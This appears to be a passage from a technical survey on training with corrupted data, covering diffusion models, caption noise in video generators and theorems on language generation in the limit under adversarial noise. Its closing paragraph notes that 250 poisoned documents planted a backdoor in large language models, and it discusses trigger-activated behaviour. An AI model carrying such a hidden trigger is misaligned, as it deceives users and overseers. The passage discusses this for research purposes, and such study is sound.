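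*Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* reports experiments with more than 50 image generators. Between 2.5% and 20% of the labels in ImageNet were randomly changed, or captions were swapped in CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. Corruption of up to 7.5% improved the FID and made the images more diverse, but larger amounts eventually made the results worse. The advantage of slight corruption remained after the models were fine-tuned to follow outlines and other spatial instructions.

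The paper also offers a theorem. Suppose the images of a class follow a bell curve with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, and the network's estimate of the noise is a linear function for each class. Training adds Gaussian noise of size γ to the label's numerical representation. Without this noise, the model generates a bell curve with exactly the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of its n training images for that class. With it, the model generates one with

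mean = μ̂/(1+γ²)

covariance = Σ̂ + (γ²/(1+γ²))·|μ̂|²·I.

The images become more varied. They can also come closer to the true distribution, because a finite sample has slightly too little spread on average, by a factor of (n−1)/n. The theorem states that if γ is at most of order 1/√n, the noise lowers the expected squared Wasserstein distance from the truth by at least the order of γ²d/n. (This version of the distance squares how far each sample moves.)

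The predicted improvement is very small. In one dimension, with a true mean of 1, a thousand images and γ² = 0.001, the squared distance starts at about 0.0015 and falls by only 0.000002, or roughly 0.1%. In the paper's experiments, adding noise to the label representations of an ImageNet model lowered its FID from 9.44 to 6.91, or by 27%, and three other models improved by 3% to 18%. FID is also a squared Wasserstein distance, between bell curves fitted to image features, so the theorem seems unable to account for gains of this size.

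The theorem also does not cover wrong labels, because it assumes that each class's part of the network sees only images of that class, and a flipped label puts an image in the wrong class. It also assumes that guidance is off, while the experiments used it. Guidance could explain why slight corruption did little harm. By the same idealised calculation, with 1,000 classes, 7.5% random errors and a guidance strength of 2, practically every image would show the right class. But guidance does not explain why the corruption helped. The paper's interpretation is that noise stops a model from reproducing its training set too closely, which may also hold for real networks even if the linear model understates the effect.

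Later work on video generators is less encouraging. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Alphabet*, trained models with 800 million parameters on artificial clips of moving letters, so they could check every detail of a video against its caption. Performance dropped sharply as captions became less accurate or less complete, and wrong details did more damage than missing ones. Models trained on corrupted captions needed up to two to four times as much compute to reach the same validation loss. Guidance helped somewhat at every level of caption quality. After moderate corruption, fine-tuning on clean captions recovered at most 55% of the lost pixel accuracy.

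These tests compare each video with its own caption, whereas the FID can improve even if some images do not match their prompts. *Slight Corruption* also found a closer match between images and captions, but it measured this with CLIP on guided samples, where random errors are hard to see.

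## What can be guaranteed without assuming random sampling?

Most of the theories so far treat training data as random draws from a distribution. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) instead describes learning as a game without probabilities. A language is any infinite set of strings, and the learner knows a collection of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one of them, the target, and lists its strings one at a time, in any order, but every string must eventually appear. After each string, the learner answers with a string that is not yet on the list. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every answer belongs to the target.

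Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some learner succeeds for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One such collection contains every language whose strings a computer program can list.

### Why generating is easier than identifying

In an older version of the game, which Gold introduced in 1967, the learner has to identify the target. This is impossible even for some very simple collections. Suppose the target is either all the whole numbers from 1 upwards or all of them with a single number missing. The adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "all of them", then skips the next number. If the learner never changes its guess, the adversary never lists the skipped number, and the guess is wrong. If the learner switches to "all except the skipped number", the adversary lists that number and carries on until the learner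 switches back, then skips another number. So the learner can keep changing its guess forever. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that identification can be impossible even if the adversary lists strings only slightly out of order.

A learner can easily generate from the same collection by always answering with a number larger than any it has seen or given before. The target is missing at most one number, so the learner makes at most one mistake and never has to identify the missing number.

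An algorithm by Charikar and Pabbaraju works for any countable collection. At step n, it takes the first n languages and discards any that lack a string on the list. It then intersects the remaining ones in order, as long as the intersection stays infinite, and answers with a new string from the result. Every language numbered before the target either contains the whole target or eventually drops out. From some step on, the algorithm therefore always includes the target among the languages it intersects, so its answers are valid.

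### Finitely many invalid strings

A single invalid string breaks this algorithm by making it discard the target. Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, let the adversary insert any finite number of invalid strings, and the learner doesn't know how many there are or where. They define four kinds of success, which differ in what may affect how many examples the learner needs before its answers are always valid.

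| Kind of success | What the number of examples may depend on | Collections that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, noise-independent | The collection only | Not even all collections of two languages |
| Uniform, noise-dependent | Also the number of invalid strings | All finite collections |
| Non-uniform, noise-dependent | Also the target | All countable collections |
| Noisy generation in the limit | Also the order of the list | All countable collections |

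They also give an exact criterion for uniform, noise-dependent generation. If the list may contain up to i invalid strings, a language is still possible when it lacks at most i of the strings seen so far. A string is safe if every possible language contains it. The noisy closure dimension at level i is the size of the largest set of examples that leaves at least one language possible but only finitely many strings safe. A collection of languages allows this kind of generation exactly when the dimension is finite for every i. Once the learner has seen more examples than the dimension, it can always output a new safe string. If the dimension is infinite, the adversary can present arbitrarily many examples that leave only finitely many strings safe, and then present those safe strings too. Any new string the learner outputs is then missing from some possible language.

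*Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how much damage one invalid string can do. The strings form a grid with infinitely many infinite columns, and each language is the union of one or more columns. Without noise, the learner needs only one example to generate valid strings, because every other string in that example's column is also valid. If one example may be invalid, the adversary can show one string from each of a thousand columns, and no column is then guaranteed to be in the language, because any of the thousand strings might be the invalid one. The learner can still succeed in the limit by always generating from the column of the latest example. All its answers are valid once the invalid string has passed, but it cannot determine when that has happened.

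Li and Zhang proved that if uniform or non-uniform generation is possible for a collection with one invalid string, it is possible with any finite number, so it is enough to check the noisy closure dimension at level 1. For generation in the limit, however, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang found uncountable collections for which generation is possible with i invalid strings but not with i + 1.

Mehrotra and colleagues give a short proof that every countable collection tolerates finite corruption, including finitely many omitted strings. They enlarge the collection with every version of each language made by adding and removing finitely many strings. The enlarged collection is still countable, and the corrupted list is a perfect list of one of its members, so an ordinary learner succeeds on that member. The learner's answers can't already be on the list, so once all the inserted strings have appeared,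 every answer belongs to the real target.

### When the invalid strings never stop

Mehrotra and colleagues proved that every countable collection remains generatable even if the adversary keeps inserting invalid strings forever, as long as the invalid share of the first n strings tends to zero as n grows. The adversary may also omit any number of valid strings, provided that it still lists infinitely many, because the learner only has to avoid invalid answers and need not cover the whole target.

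If the share of invalid strings may stay as high as a constant c, generation fails for some collections of languages. A list is acceptable for a language if, in the long run, at most a share c of its strings fall outside that language. Generation is possible exactly when, whenever one list is acceptable for every language in a finite group from the collection, those languages have infinitely many strings in common.

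One example uses three languages: the whole numbers not divisible by 3, those that do not leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, and those that do not leave remainder 2.

- If at most 30% of the list is invalid, the learner succeeds. The most common remainder on the list always makes up at least a third of it, so in a long list it cannot be the forbidden one. The learner answers with a new number that has this remainder.
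- If up to 34% may be invalid, the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each remainder makes up about a third of the list, so the list is acceptable for all three languages. But no number belongs to all three, so every answer is wrong for one of them, and at least one language receives wrong answers forever.

As under Huber contamination, the adversary succeeds by making the same data fit several targets. Any collection of k languages is safe if less than 1/k of the list is invalid, because some fixed share of the list then belongs to every language that is still possible.

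The proof for a vanishing share extends this counting to infinitely many languages. The learner gives language 1 a tolerance of 1/4 and halves the tolerance for each later language. A language's score is its number plus the earliest step since which the share of the list outside that language has stayed within its tolerance. If that share keeps exceeding the tolerance, the score keeps rising. The learner then intersects languages in order of increasing score for as long as the intersection stays infinite.

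The invalid share tends to zero, so the target eventually stays within its tolerance and its score stops rising. Only finitely many languages can keep a score that low, and eventually this group stops changing. The tolerances add up to 1/2, so at least half the list belongs to every language in the group, and because the list keeps growing, these languages share infinitely many strings. The learner therefore always includes the target in its intersection, so its answers are valid. If every language had the same tolerance, the sum could exceed 1 and this argument would fail.

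### Why coverage is harder to protect than validity

A learner can succeed in this game while producing almost nothing of interest. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a program that only counts, in grammatical sentences, would qualify as a generator of English. Kleinberg and Wei therefore proposed measuring the density of generation. Their measure lists the target's strings in a fixed order and takes the share of the first n that the learner ever produces. The lower density is the limit inferior of this share as n grows, which is roughly the highest level that the share eventually stays above. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that, with clean data, a lower density of 1/2 is possible for every countable collection. No learner can guarantee more, because strings that the adversary lists before the learner produces them do not count.

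Finite corruption does not lower this guarantee, but infinitely many invalid strings can destroy it, even if they appear rarely. Suppose the target is either all the whole numbers or only the squares. At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the adversary lists the next non-square, and at all other steps it lists the next square.

| Length of the list, n | Share of the list that is not square | Share of the numbers up to n that are squares |
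|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.1% |

The list is a complete, error-free list of the whole numbers, but it is also a list of the squares with a vanishing share of invalid strings. To be valid in both cases, the learner's answers must eventually all be squares. If the target is all the whole numbers, its answers then have density zero, even though the data contained no errors. A learner that only needs valid answers can restrict itself to those that all the candidates share, but these may be a tiny fraction of the target.

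Mehrotra and colleagues also study a stricter measure, the density of everything that the learner could produce at a given moment. Even finite corruption can keep this density from staying high. At any moment, the non-squares listed so far might all be errors, so the adversary can list squares until the learner restricts its output to squares, then resume listing other numbers, and repeat this forever. The learner can still cover the whole target at infinitely many moments, but there is no point after which it always does.

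Omissions alone do less damage. Kleinberg and Wei proved that if the listed strings have a lower density of α in the target, the best density a learner can guarantee is α/2 (restated in *Flood and Harvest*, 2026). But the learner must allow for the omissions. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) gives an example in which an algorithm designed for complete lists produces only odd numbers when the target contains only even ones. An adapted version achieves a density of α/2.

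A learner can also achieve positive density despite a vanishing share of invalid strings if the adversary cannot list hard strings too early. Suppose each language is ordered from easy to hard, and any valid string listed at step n must be among the first Mn strings of the target. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that a learner that knows M can then achieve a density as close as desired to 1/(2M), even with omissions. The adversary in the squares example breaks this rule for every M, because the nth square is at position n² in the whole numbers. The rule is modelled on curriculum learning, which trains on easy examples first. Independent random draws can break it, because a heavy-tailed distribution can produce hard strings early.

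### How many mistakes?

All these theorems hold without independent samples and for any choice of invalid strings within each theorem's limits. But a guarantee in the limit does not bound the number of rounds before mistakes end. For example, the collection of all languages that lack only finitely many whole numbers is countable, so a learner can succeed in the limit. But for any number of rounds T, the target might lack exactly the learner's first T answers, making them all wrong. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) uses this collection to show that countability alone gives no bound on the rate of mistakes.

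Finite collections do have such bounds. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold proved in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) that with N candidate languages and m invalid strings, a learner can keep its total number of mistakes to at most

2(m + log₂N).

With 1,000 languages and 250 invalid strings, the bound is about 520 mistakes, however long the list becomes. It depends on the number of invalid strings, not their share of the list.

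For a finite collection of N languages, Li and colleagues show that over T rounds the learner makes at most √(8T·log₂N) more mistakes than there are invalid examples on the list. With 1,000 languages, a million rounds and 1% invalid examples, the learner makes at most about 18,900 mistakes, or 1.9% of its answers. Over 100 million rounds, the limit falls to 1.1%. The guaranteed limit on the error rate therefore approaches the poisoned fraction, which is also the rate at which a faithful learner would reproduce invalid text. No learner can do better in the worst case. In the example with remainders, when the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on, every answer is wrong for one of the three languages, so at least a third of the answers are wrong for at least one of them.

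Li and colleagues extend the result to infinite collections with a finite Littlestone dimension d, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best method for predicting, one string at a time, whether strings belong to the target. The excess over the number of invalid examples is then at most of order √(d·T·log(1 + T/d)). Panigrahi and colleagues consider only clean lists, but they let learners keep making mistakes forever at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they construct an uncountable collection that a learner can generate at that error rate but no lower.

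### The distance from real training

The learner in these theorems needs a list of candidate languages that includes the target, and nobody has such a list for the text on the web. It must also be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate language, which is enough for finite corruption. For endless corruption, the algorithm must also determine whether several languages have infinitely many strings in common, which no finite number of such checks can settle in general. *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) has begun to study which collections of languages allow efficient algorithms. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) builds on the method of Mehrotra and colleagues to limit the influence of any single example, while tolerating the same noise and omissions.

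The condition that the invalid share tends to zero also concerns an infinite list, so no finite dataset can satisfy or violate it. A fixed number of poisoned documents in ever larger datasets would satisfy it. Yet 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models trained on up to 260 billion tokens. The theorems do not rule this out, because their learner rejects candidate languages that fit the list badly, whereas training by likelihood rewards a model for imitating every document. The game also has no prompts, so it cannot represent a model that writes valid text until a trigger appears.
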